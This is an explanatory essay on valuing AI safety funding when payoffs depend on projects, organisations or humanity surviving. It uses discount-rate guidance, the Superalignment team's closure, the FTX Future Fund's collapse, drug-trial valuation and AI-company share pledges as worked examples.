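# Valuing AI safety investments whose payoffs depend on the project not failing first

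## Expected value when a payoff depends on survival

Most AI safety work costs money now and brings its benefits later, and a project can fail in between for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. Suppose a charity funds a small research group for three years to build a tool that detects when an AI model is deceiving its users. The tool will be valuable if the group finishes it, but if the group runs out of money in the second year, the charity will have paid for an unfinished tool.

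Economists usually value a gamble like this by its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. If the finished tool is worth 100 units of benefit, the half-finished one is worth nothing, and the group has an 80 percent chance of lasting three years, the grant has an expected value of 80 units. The 80 percent is a survival probability, the chance that whatever the payoff depends on still exists when the payoff is due. If the group would leave behind published papers worth 30 units when it closed (the project's salvage value), the expected value rises to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 30 = 86 units.

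The payoff in this example depends on an organisation surviving, but other payoffs depend on timing. A programme that takes six years to turn students into safety researchers does little good if dangerous AI arrives in four, even if the programme itself is healthy. Work that mainly benefits future generations depends on humanity surviving, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could cancel the benefit long after the AI research had succeeded. The arithmetic is the same in all these cases, though the numbers differ enormously.

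### The basic formula

The formula needs two risks. The target risk, p, is the chance of the failure that the investor wants to make less likely, such as a disaster caused by AI. The background risk, q, is the chance of any other failure that would cancel the payoff and that the investment does not affect. If V is the value of getting through both, if either failure leaves nothing, and if the two are independent of each other, then

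expected value = (1 − p)(1 − q)V.

If the target risk p and the background risk q are both 20 percent and V = 100, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64 units. A safety project that lowers p to 19 percent raises the expected value to 0.81 × 0.8 × 100 = 64.8 units, so the project is worth 0.8 units. In general, lowering p by one percentage point is worth 0.01(1 − q)V. If q were 10 percent instead of 20, the same project would be worth 0.9 units, so halving the background risk makes it an eighth more valuable.

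The value of an absolute reduction, measured in percentage points, does not depend on the starting level of the target risk. A cut from 20 to 19 percent is worth as much as a cut from 90 to 89, because each prevents the target failure in one possible future in a hundred. A relative reduction cuts the risk by a fraction of itself, so its value is proportional to the starting risk. If a project removes a tenth of the target risk, its value is 0.1 × p(1 − q)V. With q at 20 percent, that is 0.4 units when p is 5 percent, 1.6 units when p is 20 percent and 4 units when p is 50 percent.

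Two people can therefore agree that a project "reduces the risk by 10 percent" and still disagree widely about its value. Starting from 20 percent, a relative reduction of 10 percent lowers the risk to 18 percent and is worth 1.6 units, while a reduction of 10 percentage points lowers it to 10 percent and is worth 8. Which one applies depends on how the project works. A monitoring system that catches one in ten dangerous failures, however many there are, gives a relative reduction, so a pessimist about AI should value it more highly than an optimist does. But a pessimist may also think the problem is harder, and so expect the system to catch a smaller share of failures.

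### Why the target risk does not discount the work against it

The risk that AI destroys everything may reduce the value of other work done today, but it is not a reason to discount safety work that aims to prevent it. Such a discount would multiply the project's 0.8 units by a further 0.8, the chance that the target failure does not happen, and understate the project's value as 0.64.

Counting possible futures shows the mistake. Out of 1,000 futures, the target failure ruins 200, and the project rescues ten of those. Background failures then ruin two of the ten, leaving eight worth 100 units each. That is 800 units spread over 1,000 futures, or an expected value of 0.8 units. The project adds nothing in the 800 futures that would have avoided the target failure anyway, so its value should not be multiplied by the chance of being in one of them. The error grows with the target risk. At a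 risk of 90 percent, the extra multiplication would shrink the project's estimated value tenfold, just when people might most want the project.

In *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (2016) observes that the likelier your house is to burn down, the less willing you will be to spend on interior decoration, and the more willing you will be to pave a clearance that keeps fire away. The value of the decoration depends on the house surviving but does nothing to help it survive, while the clearance reduces the risk of fire.

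Ng also cautions that a higher probability of extinction can either raise or lower willingness to pay, the most people would give up to reduce that probability. Under the formula, both seem possible. Willingness to pay rises if the work removes a fixed fraction of the risk, since there is more risk to remove. It falls if the danger stays just as high afterwards, since the future that the work saves is then likely to be short, which lowers V. Much therefore depends on the "time of perils" hypothesis, that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period.

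*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that people who acknowledge a risk of human extinction become more impatient, and that a greater threat of extinction therefore weakens the incentive to invest in avoiding it. Its economic model assigns a fixed extinction risk to every period, and nobody in it can spend anything to lower that risk, so the conclusion applies to the decoration but not to the fire clearance. The paper itself allows an exception where people believe that an intervention would lower the risk. This exception is wide, because hardly anyone would pay for prevention they expected to fail. The paradox is still a plausible account of why frightened societies might neglect long-term investment in general, and a fair warning about extinction risks that a given project does not reduce.

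The same risk can be background risk at one time and target risk at another. The six-year training programme may exist to prevent an AI catastrophe, but a catastrophe in year three would still cancel its payoff, because the students would not yet have done any research. The risk of catastrophe is therefore background risk for the first six years and target risk only afterwards. Cotton-Barratt (2015) points out in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that work that pays off far in the future has a lower expected value because people may not be around to face the later risks, or unforeseen events may ruin what they have prepared. To calculate how much lower, an investor needs an annual probability of failure.

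### From a yearly hazard to a discount rate

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a failure happens, given that it has not happened yet. If 100 research groups each face a 3 percent yearly hazard of closing, on average 97 are still open after one year. The next year's 3 percent applies only to those 97, so about 94 are open after two. After ten years the share still open is 0.97^10, or about 74 percent. Subtracting 3 percentage points for each year would have given 70 percent. A constant yearly hazard h leaves a survival probability of (1 − h)^t after t years. If failure can happen at any moment and h is the continuous rate, the survival probability is e^(−ht), which for 3 percent and ten years is also about 74 percent.

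A benefit of 100 units that is due in ten years and depends on one of these groups is thus worth about 74 units today. Ignoring the hazard and discounting the benefit at about 3.1 percent a year (dividing it by 1.031 ten times) gives the same figure. A steady chance of failure and a steady discount rate have the same effect on the benefit's present value.

Economists first worked this out for human lifetimes. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, studied how people should spread their spending over a life of unknown length, whereas earlier models had assumed a known date of death. Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury (2012), in *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality*, explain that Yaari gave a rigorous basis to Irving Fisher's earlier claim that an uncertain lifetime makes people behave as though they were more impatient.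 Mathematically, the mortality rate is added to the person's own discount rate. Someone who discounts next year's pleasures by 2 percent out of impatience, and who faces a 3 percent chance of dying before then, discounts them by about 5 percent in all.

The hazard can change over time. *Habit Formation, Labor Supply, and the Dynamics of Retirement and Annuitization* (2026) compares two 60-year-olds. One thinks 60 is the most likely age of death and has a very high effective discount rate from the start. The other thinks 80 is the most likely age, has a low rate for many years, and would gain a lot from an annuity, which pays an income for life.

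The appropriate discount rate also depends on whose survival the payoff requires. Growiec and Prettner separate the yearly chance that an individual dies from the yearly chance that humanity dies out. With illustrative values of 1 percent and 0.1 percent, a selfish individual should discount the future at about 1.1 percent a year, since either event ends that person's enjoyment. A planner who cares equally about every generation, in a population of constant size, should use only the 0.1 percent, because newborn people replace the dead. Similarly, researchers leave a field all the time, but their departures reduce its expected payoff very little if others take over their work. Using the turnover rate of individual researchers to value a whole field would therefore make the estimate far too low.

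### Impatience, wealth and catastrophe

Published discount rates usually mix the chance of failure with other things. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected to this in *The Further Future* (1983), using the example of radiation escaping from stored waste. At a discount rate of 5 percent, he wrote, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. (Yearly compounding gives about 300 million, which hardly weakens the point.) The argument that the distant deaths deserve less weight because medicine will probably have found a remedy by then is about how likely those deaths are, and gives no reason to think a death matters less because it comes later.

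Ng concludes that we should discount future welfare only for the uncertainty of its coming about, at a rate of 0.01 percent a year or less, even though Ng accepts rates of about 5 percent for future consumption. Some philosophers prefer to keep the language of discounting. Kian Mintz-Woo, for instance, defends a positive discount rate on welfare for decisions under risk. The wording matters little when valuing a safety investment, provided that the rate reflects only probabilities.

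The Green Book is the British government's manual for judging whether public projects are worth their cost. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), in the edition published in February, sets the standard discount rate at 3.5 percent a year for the first 30 years and lists its components separately. Half a percentage point reflects society's preference for having benefits sooner, and one point allows for catastrophic risk. The other two points are a wealth effect, because the Treasury expects people to grow richer by 2 percent a year and an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one.

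At the full rate, a benefit of £100 in 30 years is worth about £36 today. The catastrophe allowance alone would reduce it to £74, impatience alone to £86 and the wealth effect alone to £55, so the wealth effect lowers the value most. An extra year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise, so HM Treasury drops the wealth effect for health benefits and discounts them at 1.5 percent. An AI safety estimate that counts lives saved should leave it out for the same reason.

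Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government on the economics of climate change put the risk of catastrophe far lower, at 0.1 percent a year. Stern used this rate to account for the possibility that future people will never exist, which he saw as almost the only ethical reason to give their welfare less weight. The table converts these rates into survival probabilities.

| Yearly hazard | Source of the figure | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
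|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Ng's upper limit | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | Stern's review | 99.0% | 97.0% | 90.5% |
| 1% | Green Book catastrophe allowance, read as a pure hazard | 90.4% | 74.0% | 36.6% |
| 3% | The research group above | 73.7% | 40.1% | 4.8% |

The top two rows hardly differ over a decade, so a funder of a ten-year project could ignore both. Over a century, the choice between 0.1 and 1 percent changes the expected value by a factor of about two and a half.

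The 1 percent in the Green Book row covers unpredictable disruptions unconnected to the project under appraisal, such as natural disasters, plus a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with national income. The Treasury does not present it as the yearly chance of extinction. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study commissioned by HM Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) criticise the existing allowance for combining existential risk, individual mortality and the risk of obsolescence in unspecified amounts. They would keep the 1 percent but justify it purely as a premium for the link with national income, move obsolescence into the estimate of a project's benefits, and leave individual mortality out of the rate.

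In its terms of reference for that review, the UK government notes that a high catastrophe allowance implies consuming relatively more in the near term. That is sound advice for decoration but could be exactly wrong for a fire clearance. Freeman and Groom propose a special discount rate for projects close to the fire clearance case. Projects that pay off most in bad times, such as pandemic preparedness, would be discounted at 1.5 percent, compared with 3 percent for ordinary projects. At the lower rate, a £100 benefit in 30 years would be worth £64 today instead of £41. These rates are recommendations to the Treasury, not its policy.

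Their reasoning differs from the argument about target risk because a pandemic programme delivers its benefits when society is poorer, and a pound is worth more to poorer people. Freeman and Groom use the same logic to take half a percentage point off the risk-free part of the rate, since the prospect of a severe slump gives everyone a reason to save. So a disaster that leaves survivors poorer can lower the proper discount rate, while one that leaves nobody to enjoy the benefit raises it. An estimate that treats both simply as "catastrophe" may adjust the rate in the wrong direction.

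### Counting the same failure twice

A chance of failure can be included in either the forecast of benefits or the discount rate, so it is easy to count it twice. Suppose the director of a research group expects a project to yield 100 units in ten years if the group survives, and lowers the forecast to 74 to allow for a 3 percent yearly chance of closure. A funder then discounts that forecast by the same 3 percent a year and gets 54 units. The right answer is 74, because the forecast already accounts for the chance of closure.

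Freeman and Groom state that for any adjustment to the discount rate, an equivalent adjustment to the expected benefits gives the same present value. An appraisal can therefore account for the risk of failure in either the discount rate or the expected benefits, but doing both would count the risk twice. HM Treasury's definition of the catastrophe allowance makes double counting less likely by limiting the allowance to risks that appraisals do not normally include.

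In AI safety, this double counting is harder to spot because the numbers often come from people's overall judgements. A researcher who gives a project a 10 percent chance of helping may already have accounted for the risk that dangerous AI arrives before the project ends. Multiplying that 10 percent by the probability that AI arrives late enough would then count the risk twice. Anyone using the estimate has to find out whether the researcher meant 10 percent overall or 10 percent assuming the project finishes in time.

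### Multiplying failures that go together

The formula multiplies survival probabilities, which is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose a project needs both its research group and its main donor to last, and each has a 20 percent chance of failing. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.8, a 64 percent chance that both last. But suppose half of each risk comes from a 10 percent chance of a financial crash that would ruin both. If there is no crash, each fails independently with a chance of one in nine, which keeps its total risk at 20 percent. The chance that both last is then 0.9 × 8/9 × 8/9, or about 71 percent. If the two always failed together, it would be 80 percent. Assuming independence therefore understates the project's chance of survival in this example.

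Shared risk makes back-up plans less reliable. If either of two groups could finish the work alone and their risks are independent, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one survives. The possibility of a crash that hits both lowers this to about 89 percent, and if the groups always fail together, the second adds no protection. A funder who supports several organisations as back-ups for one another has therefore bought less protection than multiplying their separate chances of failure suggests if they all depend on the same source of money.

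Survival chances in different years can also be correlated. Huang and colleagues consider a 65-year-old with a 37 percent chance of reaching 90 and a 5 percent chance of reaching 100. If mortality rates follow a known path, a member of that group who reaches 90 has a 0.05/0.37, or 13.5 percent, chance of reaching 100. If the rates can change unpredictably, nobody can know that later chance in advance, and simply multiplying yearly survival chances no longer works. The same problem arises whenever the hazard rate is uncertain, as it is for human extinction.

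For safety work, the most awkward link is between target and background risk. Futures in which AI would have caused a disaster may also be unusually dangerous in other ways, for example because governments are close to war. Suppose the background risk averages 20 percent over all futures but is 50 percent in those where the target failure would have occurred. Preventing one percentage point of the target failure is then worth 0.01 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.5 units, rather than the 0.8 given by the simple formula. In 0.01(1 − q)V, q should therefore be the background risk in the futures where the work prevents the target failure, which can be much higher than the average.

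## Safety work inside an organisation that may close: OpenAI's Superalignment team and the FTX Future Fund

Safety work often stops because the organisation behind it closes, whether or not money remains. The FTX Future Fund, a charity that paid for work on humanity's long-term prospects, shut in November 2022 because its donor's business had collapsed. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control very advanced AI, ended in May 2024 while the company was growing fast.

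### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The team focused on systems much smarter than humans. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years and promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured, spread over the same period. The team would first build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Most of the payoff would therefore come late, because a partly built automated researcher would do very little research.

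The team lasted about ten months. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said that its compute never came close to the promised 20 percent. The team received a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budgets, and managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. The six spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. But Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

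According to one of Kahn's sources, the team never learned whether the 20 percent meant 20 percent in each year, 5 percent in each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The schedule matters a great deal if the team may not last. Suppose OpenAI owed the team 20 units of compute over four years, delivered at the start of each year, and the team had a 20 percent chance of closing each year. Four equal instalments of 5 units would have an expected total of 5 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512), or 14.8 units. With 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth, the expected total falls to 11.1. If the team closed in its first year, it would have received 5 of the 20 units on the even schedule but only 1 on the late one, even if OpenAI had delivered everything on time.

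The chance of closure also changed over the team's life. Ilya Sutskever, its other leader and an OpenAI co-founder, voted as a board member in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work. Kahn's sources said that the team had lost the only member with enough influence to get it compute, though one of them thought the shortage dated from the team's beginning. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and the company then disbanded the team and reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained. A constant yearly hazard would not have reflected how heavily the team's prospects depended on one person's standing with management, or how much they worsened within a few days.

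Investors valued OpenAI itself at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, up from $852 billion in March, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). An investor who had used the company's chance of survival to value the team's work would have been far too optimistic. For example, if a company has a 3 percent chance of failing each year and a team inside it has a 40 percent chance of closing each year, the company has an 89 percent chance of lasting four years and the team has a 13 percent chance.

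Former employee Rosie Campbell testified in court that OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team at the end of 2024 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as a person.) She dated the end of Superalignment to about the same time, but Kahn's report from May 2024 is more reliable on that date. Two safety teams under the same management are poor back-ups for each other, as are two research groups that depend on one donor.

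### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund's money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. At its launch in February 2022, the fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion (Fortune, 2022). By the summer it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for work on AI, but they totalled only about $20 million. The fund said it had awarded $160 million in total by the start of September.

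It is less clear how much of this money reached the grantees. *Future Fund*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers), gives a total of around $100 million in grants. Some of the difference may be money that the fund promised but never paid, but neither total separates promises from payments. When FTX collapsed, the fund's staff resigned together. In an open letter reposted by Binance, a rival exchange, they wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund might not honour many of its promises.

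Grantees still waiting for instalments were the most exposed. The investigative newsroom ProPublica had a grant from Building a Stronger Future, another Bankman-Fried charity, with payments due in April 2023 and April 2024. Fortune reported that the charity put both on hold while it examined its finances. ProPublica's leaders told staff they would continue the work with other resources. An established newsroom can do that more easily than a new research group with a single donor.

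Suppose a donor promises a group $1 million at the start of each of three years and has a 20 percent chance of collapsing each year. The group can expect 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = $2.44 million, or 81 percent of the promise. But if its project needs all three payments, it has only a 64 percent chance of getting them, so the promise is worth less to the project than the expected sum suggests. If the group has an even chance of finding a replacement whenever the first donor fails, the yearly risk of losing its funding falls from 20 to 10 percent. After FTX collapsed, however, every grantee was looking for a new donor in the same month, so each had a worse chance of finding one than if it alone had lost its donor.

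A grantee may even have to return money it has already received. Effective Ventures, a group of charities central to effective altruism, later agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $27 million, as much as it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. A charity that has already spent such a grant on salaries has to find the money elsewhere, so the donor's collapse can leave it worse off than if it had never received the grant. A valuation should include that possible loss.

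### How drug developers value a project that may stop

Drug companies have the same problem on a larger scale, because they pay for years of trials and most drugs fail along the way. Their standard tool is risk-adjusted net present value, which Stewart and colleagues set out for biotechnology in 2001. Each cost and each benefit is multiplied by the chance that the project gets far enough to incur it, and then discounted for time:

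risk-adjusted net present value = sum over all years t of [P(benefit in t) × B − P(cost in t) × C] / (1 + r)^t.

Here B and C are the benefit and cost in year t, and r is the discount rate. The probabilities already include the risk of failure, so r must exclude it.

Drug developers can take the probabilities from past trials. The trade body BIO followed drugs in development from 2011 to 2020 and found that about 52 percent passed phase I, which mainly tests safety in a small number of people. About 29 percent of the drugs that entered phase II, which tests for early signs that a drug works, went on to phase III. Phase III compares the drug with existing treatment or a placebo in many more patients, and about 58 percent of the drugs that entered it passed. Regulators approved about 91 percent of the drugs then submitted.

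Multiplying these rates gives a drug entering phase I about an 8 percent chance of approval. The chance rises to 15 percent at the start of phase II and 52 percent at the start of phase III. The drug becomes more valuable each time because it has fewer stages left to pass, even though its chemistry has not changed. The early odds also lower the expected cost of the expensive late trials, since a company that starts phase I has only a 15 percent chance of having to pay for phase III.

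Some investors use a very high discount rate for risky projects. For a drug, a 92 percent chance of failure over ten years is equivalent to a constant chance of about 22 percent a year. But most of the risk falls in phase II, and little remains once regulators approve the drug. An investor who kept applying the same discount rate to later sales would badly undervalue an approved drug.

### A three-year safety programme

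The method applies directly to AI safety. A hypothetical programme costs $4 million in its first year, $6 million in its second and $10 million in its third, with each year's money due at the start. It has an 80 percent chance of surviving each year. If it survives all three, the research has a 30 percent chance of working.

The programme will certainly spend the first $4 million, has an 80 percent chance of reaching the second payment and a 64 percent chance of reaching the third. Its expected cost is therefore 4 + 0.8 × 6 + 0.64 × 10 = $15.2 million. The chance of a payoff is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.154. To break even, the programme needs a benefit of about $99 million, which is the expected cost divided by the chance of a payoff. Discounting at 3 percent a year, with the benefit due at the end of the third year, would raise this to about $105 million. Over such a short period,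 the discount rate therefore matters much less than the risk of closure.

Suppose the team publishes its results after the second year, and that this preserves half the benefit (the programme's salvage value) if the programme closes in the third. The chance of such a closure is 0.64 × 0.2, or 12.8 percent. Publication therefore adds 0.128 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.019 to the expected share of the benefit, and break-even falls to about $88 million. The table compares these results with other scenarios.

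| Programme | Expected cost | Expected share of benefit | Break-even benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of closure | $20.0m | 0.300 | $67m |
| 90% yearly survival, nothing left after closure | $17.5m | 0.219 | $80m |
| 80% yearly survival, nothing left after closure | $15.2m | 0.154 | $99m |
| 80% yearly survival, half the benefit left after closure in year three | $15.2m | 0.173 | $88m |
| 60% yearly survival, nothing left after closure | $11.2m | 0.065 | $173m |
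| 80% yearly survival, with a decisive test after year one | $7.4m | 0.154 | $48m |

A funder who ignored the risk of closure would accept the programme if its benefit were at least $67 million, which is much too low a threshold. Discounting the benefit for that risk but still counting the full $20 million of costs would raise the threshold to $130 million, which is too high because closure saves the money the programme has not yet spent.

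The last row is based on an idea from drug trials. If a cheap experiment at the end of the first year could show for certain whether the approach works, the programme would pay for the later years only in the 30 percent of cases worth finishing. The chance of success would stay the same, and the expected cost would fall by half. Few experiments in AI safety are that conclusive, but a weaker test would still save some of the money.

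The break-even benefit also falls as the programme goes on. After the first year, the remaining expected cost is $14 million and the chance of a payoff is 19.2 percent, so continuing is worthwhile if the benefit is at least about $73 million. At the start of the third year, $10 million buys a 24 percent chance, and a benefit of about $42 million is enough. The last year is therefore the worst time to close a sound project. An investor who expects a benefit of $80 million should not start this programme, but should finish it if someone else has paid for the first year.

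All the answers depend heavily on the yearly survival rate, and nobody has a record of AI safety teams comparable to BIO's count of drug trials. OpenAI has closed too few teams to provide such a record. An honest estimate would therefore be a range, such as the table's $80 million to $173 million for yearly survival between 90 and 60 percent.

### What outlives the organisation

OpenAI's managers closed the Superalignment team amid a dispute over priorities and after its leaders had resigned. The closure did not show that the team's ideas didn't work, so another group could still pick up the research. A drug that fails in phase II, by contrast, usually has little salvage value, because the trial has shown that it does not work well enough. The chance that a safety team closes is therefore separate from the chance that its approach fails, and anyone estimating the risk of failure should specify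 which one they mean.

Published work is the clearest example of what can be salvaged when a safety team closes. In December 2023 the Superalignment team released a paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. Researchers at any company or university can build on it. When OpenAI announced the team, it promised to share the results broadly and described the safety of other companies' models as an important part of the work. It also hoped that the team's findings would help others prepare if the team could not reach a confident solution.

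Work tied to one company's models is more fragile. A tool for spotting deception in a model might rely on that model's internal workings, the company's software and staff who know both. If the company fails, most of this is lost, although the models the tool was meant to make safe may disappear too. The loss is worst if a rival then builds an equally dangerous model that the tool does not work on. If only the team closes, the company can keep using the tool, but there may be nobody left to adapt it to the next model. An estimate of such work's value therefore needs both the probability that the team survives until the tool is ready and the probability that the company keeps using it afterwards.

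People can continue unfinished work elsewhere. Leike soon went to Anthropic, a rival AI company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had helped to run the Future Fund, was listed a year later as a contributor to OpenAI's Superalignment announcement. These moves preserve knowledge, but an estimate of the closed organisation's value should not include everything its former staff go on to do. Most of them would have had good careers anyway, so only the extra skill and experience they gained there count as salvage.

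OpenAI's decision may also have destroyed none of the team's value. The company moved the researchers into its wider research division, and Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, suggested this might work better than keeping them apart, though he granted that critics had good reason for doubt. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a new emphasis on testing the models then under development. Safety researchers who work alongside a model's builders may well have more influence on it than a separate team has. But by August 2024 nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), and reassigning people preserves little inside a company if they then leave. The long-range research suffered most, since testing current models does not replace a four-year plan for much more capable ones.

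Publishing early protects against all of these risks. In the worked example, it lowers the break-even benefit by $11 million. Even a programme that never closes loses little by publishing early, unless the results would also help someone build dangerous AI faster. Raising the yearly chance of survival from 80 to 90 percent lowers the break-even benefit by $19 million, so a financial reserve or a binding promise of compute could be worth more than early publication, depending on its price.

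### Safety money held in AI shares

Some of the largest sums that could go to AI safety are now shares in the companies building AI. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, held a stake worth about $130 billion after the company restructured in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. A tax filing put the stake at $167 billion by the end of that year, according to a New York Times report cited in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The filing also shows that the foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or about 0.02 percent of that sum. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes that much of the wealth is on paper, not cash available for grants.

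The foundation's plans are much larger than its record. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Taylor (2026), expected it to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on curing diseases, "AI resilience", jobs and community programmes. The spending on the first two is part of a $25 billion commitment. Model safety is one of three initial areas within AI resilience, alongside biosecurity and AI's effects on children, and Taylor gave no figure for it. Valuing the foundation's contribution to safety at $167 billion, or even at $25 billion, would be a serious mistake.

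Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. It had already put 846.8 million shares, 5 percent of the company, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Its seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80 percent of their own shares. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values this pledge at $112 billion, based on the $83 price. A month earlier, the pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at the last private price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

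CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the share price then rose from a low of $73.85 on 25 November to a record $122.18 on 3 December. The table values the fund's shares and the founders' pledge at these prices.

| Share price | Public Benefit Fund | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| $73.85 (low, 25 November) | $63 billion | $100 billion |
| $83.00 (first sale to the public) | $70 billion | $112 billion |
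| $122.18 (record, 3 December) | $103 billion | $165 billion |

These sums are still far from becoming grants. Anthropic's stock market filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients, and most of their shares may stay locked up for a year after the sale. Employees have pledged about $23 billion more, which Anthropic will match with shares, but most of them must also wait up to 180 days. The Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for payments. Anthropic wholly owns it, so the company controls its decisions, and the fund is not subject to the minimum yearly payout that American law requires of foundations (The New Indian Express, *From Carnegie to Claude*).

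A pledge's expected contribution to AI safety is its value multiplied by the chance that it is kept and the share that would go to safety. If a $112 billion pledge has a 50 percent chance of being kept and would devote a tenth of the money to safety, its expected contribution is $5.6 billion. The 50 percent and the tenth are illustrative, but quoting the full $112 billion as money for safety assumes that both are 100 percent.

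A safety funder does have a good reason to hold AI shares. They are likely to rise in the futures where AI advances fastest, and these may be the futures where safety work is most valuable. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. A fund with $100 million in AI shares would have $160 million if progress is fast and $40 million if it is slow, while one with $100 million in cash would keep $100 million either way. If a million dollars of safety work brings 3 units of benefit in the fast future and 1 unit in the slow one, the shares are worth (160 × 3 + 40 × 1)/2 = 260 units and the cash (100 × 3 + 100 × 1)/2 = 200. The shares do 30 percent more good although both funds expect to have the same amount of money. Some philanthropists call this mission hedging. In general,

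expected benefit per dollar invested = E[R] × E[m] + Cov(R, m),

where R is the value to which the dollar grows, m is the good that a dollar then does, and the covariance, Cov(R, m), is positive when the two tend to be high together.

Both companies' arrangements strengthen this effect. The OpenAI Foundation receives additional shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone. Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company to its fund for every 50 percent rise above a baseline. Canelakes gives the baseline as $83, so the next addition could come at about $124.50, just above the December record. With that addition, the fund would be worth about twice what it was at $83.

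The FTX Future Fund shows why the covariance between a funder's survival and the need for safety work matters. The fund also depended on one risky company, but a cryptocurrency exchange's success had little to do with how urgently the world needed AI safety work. If the exchange failed, grantees would lose their funding while their work was needed about as much as before.

But the example assumes that extra money is just as useful in the fast future. If researchers are scarce, and everything above the first $100 million brings only 1 unit per million, the shares are worth (300 + 60 + 40)/2 = 200 units and lose their advantage. If the extra money brings nothing, they are worth 170 and cash is better. The largest holders may already be in this position. A foundation that gave away $41 million while holding $167 billion was not short of assets, and a doubling of its share price would not by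 itself have funded more research. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press in the article KSL carried that spending charitable money well is hard and not "an automatic step".

One company's share price also doesn't follow AI progress very closely. The company may lose to a rival, or a government may restrict its products after an accident, just when safety work is most urgent. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic's shares fell 1.4 percent while the Nasdaq index rose about 6 percent, though a single day proves little. A fund that held several AI developers and chip makers would keep most of the link with AI progress and be less exposed to one firm's troubles.

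Large holdings also create a conflict of interest. A foundation that owns a quarter of an AI company loses money if its grants lead to rules that slow the company down. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of OpenAI's critics, asked in the Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the OpenAI Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Selling shares would ease the conflict but might weaken the foundation's control over OpenAI, and that control could be valuable for safety if the foundation used it. This is a reason for the foundation to keep enough shares to govern OpenAI, but it does not apply to donors who have no such power. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, early Anthropic investors who fund a good deal of AI safety work, moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally. This addresses their personal conflict but leaves the nonprofit exposed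 to changes in Anthropic's share price.

A funder with a long horizon has good reason to keep some AI shares, preferably in several companies, and to sell enough to cover the grants it has already promised. But the groups it supports have to pay salaries even if the shares fall. A gift of Anthropic shares worth $10 million at the record price of 3 December would have been worth $6 million at the low eight days earlier. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for research on wild animals, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. A donor can remove most of this risk for a research group by selling the shares as soon as the lockup allows and paying for all three years at the start.

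## Training safety researchers: the Center for AI Safety's estimates

A safety group with secure funding still needs researchers, and an investment in training them can fail if trainees never get a research job, choose another subject or leave the field after a year. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a model of training programmes that estimates how much useful research they produce for their cost.

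### The quality-adjusted research year

CAIS measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a full year of research (50 weeks of 40 hours) done today by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. The model converts all other research into this unit and adds it up over 60 years:

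QARYs per participant = E × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ L(t) × R(t) × P(t) × D(t) × S(t) dt.

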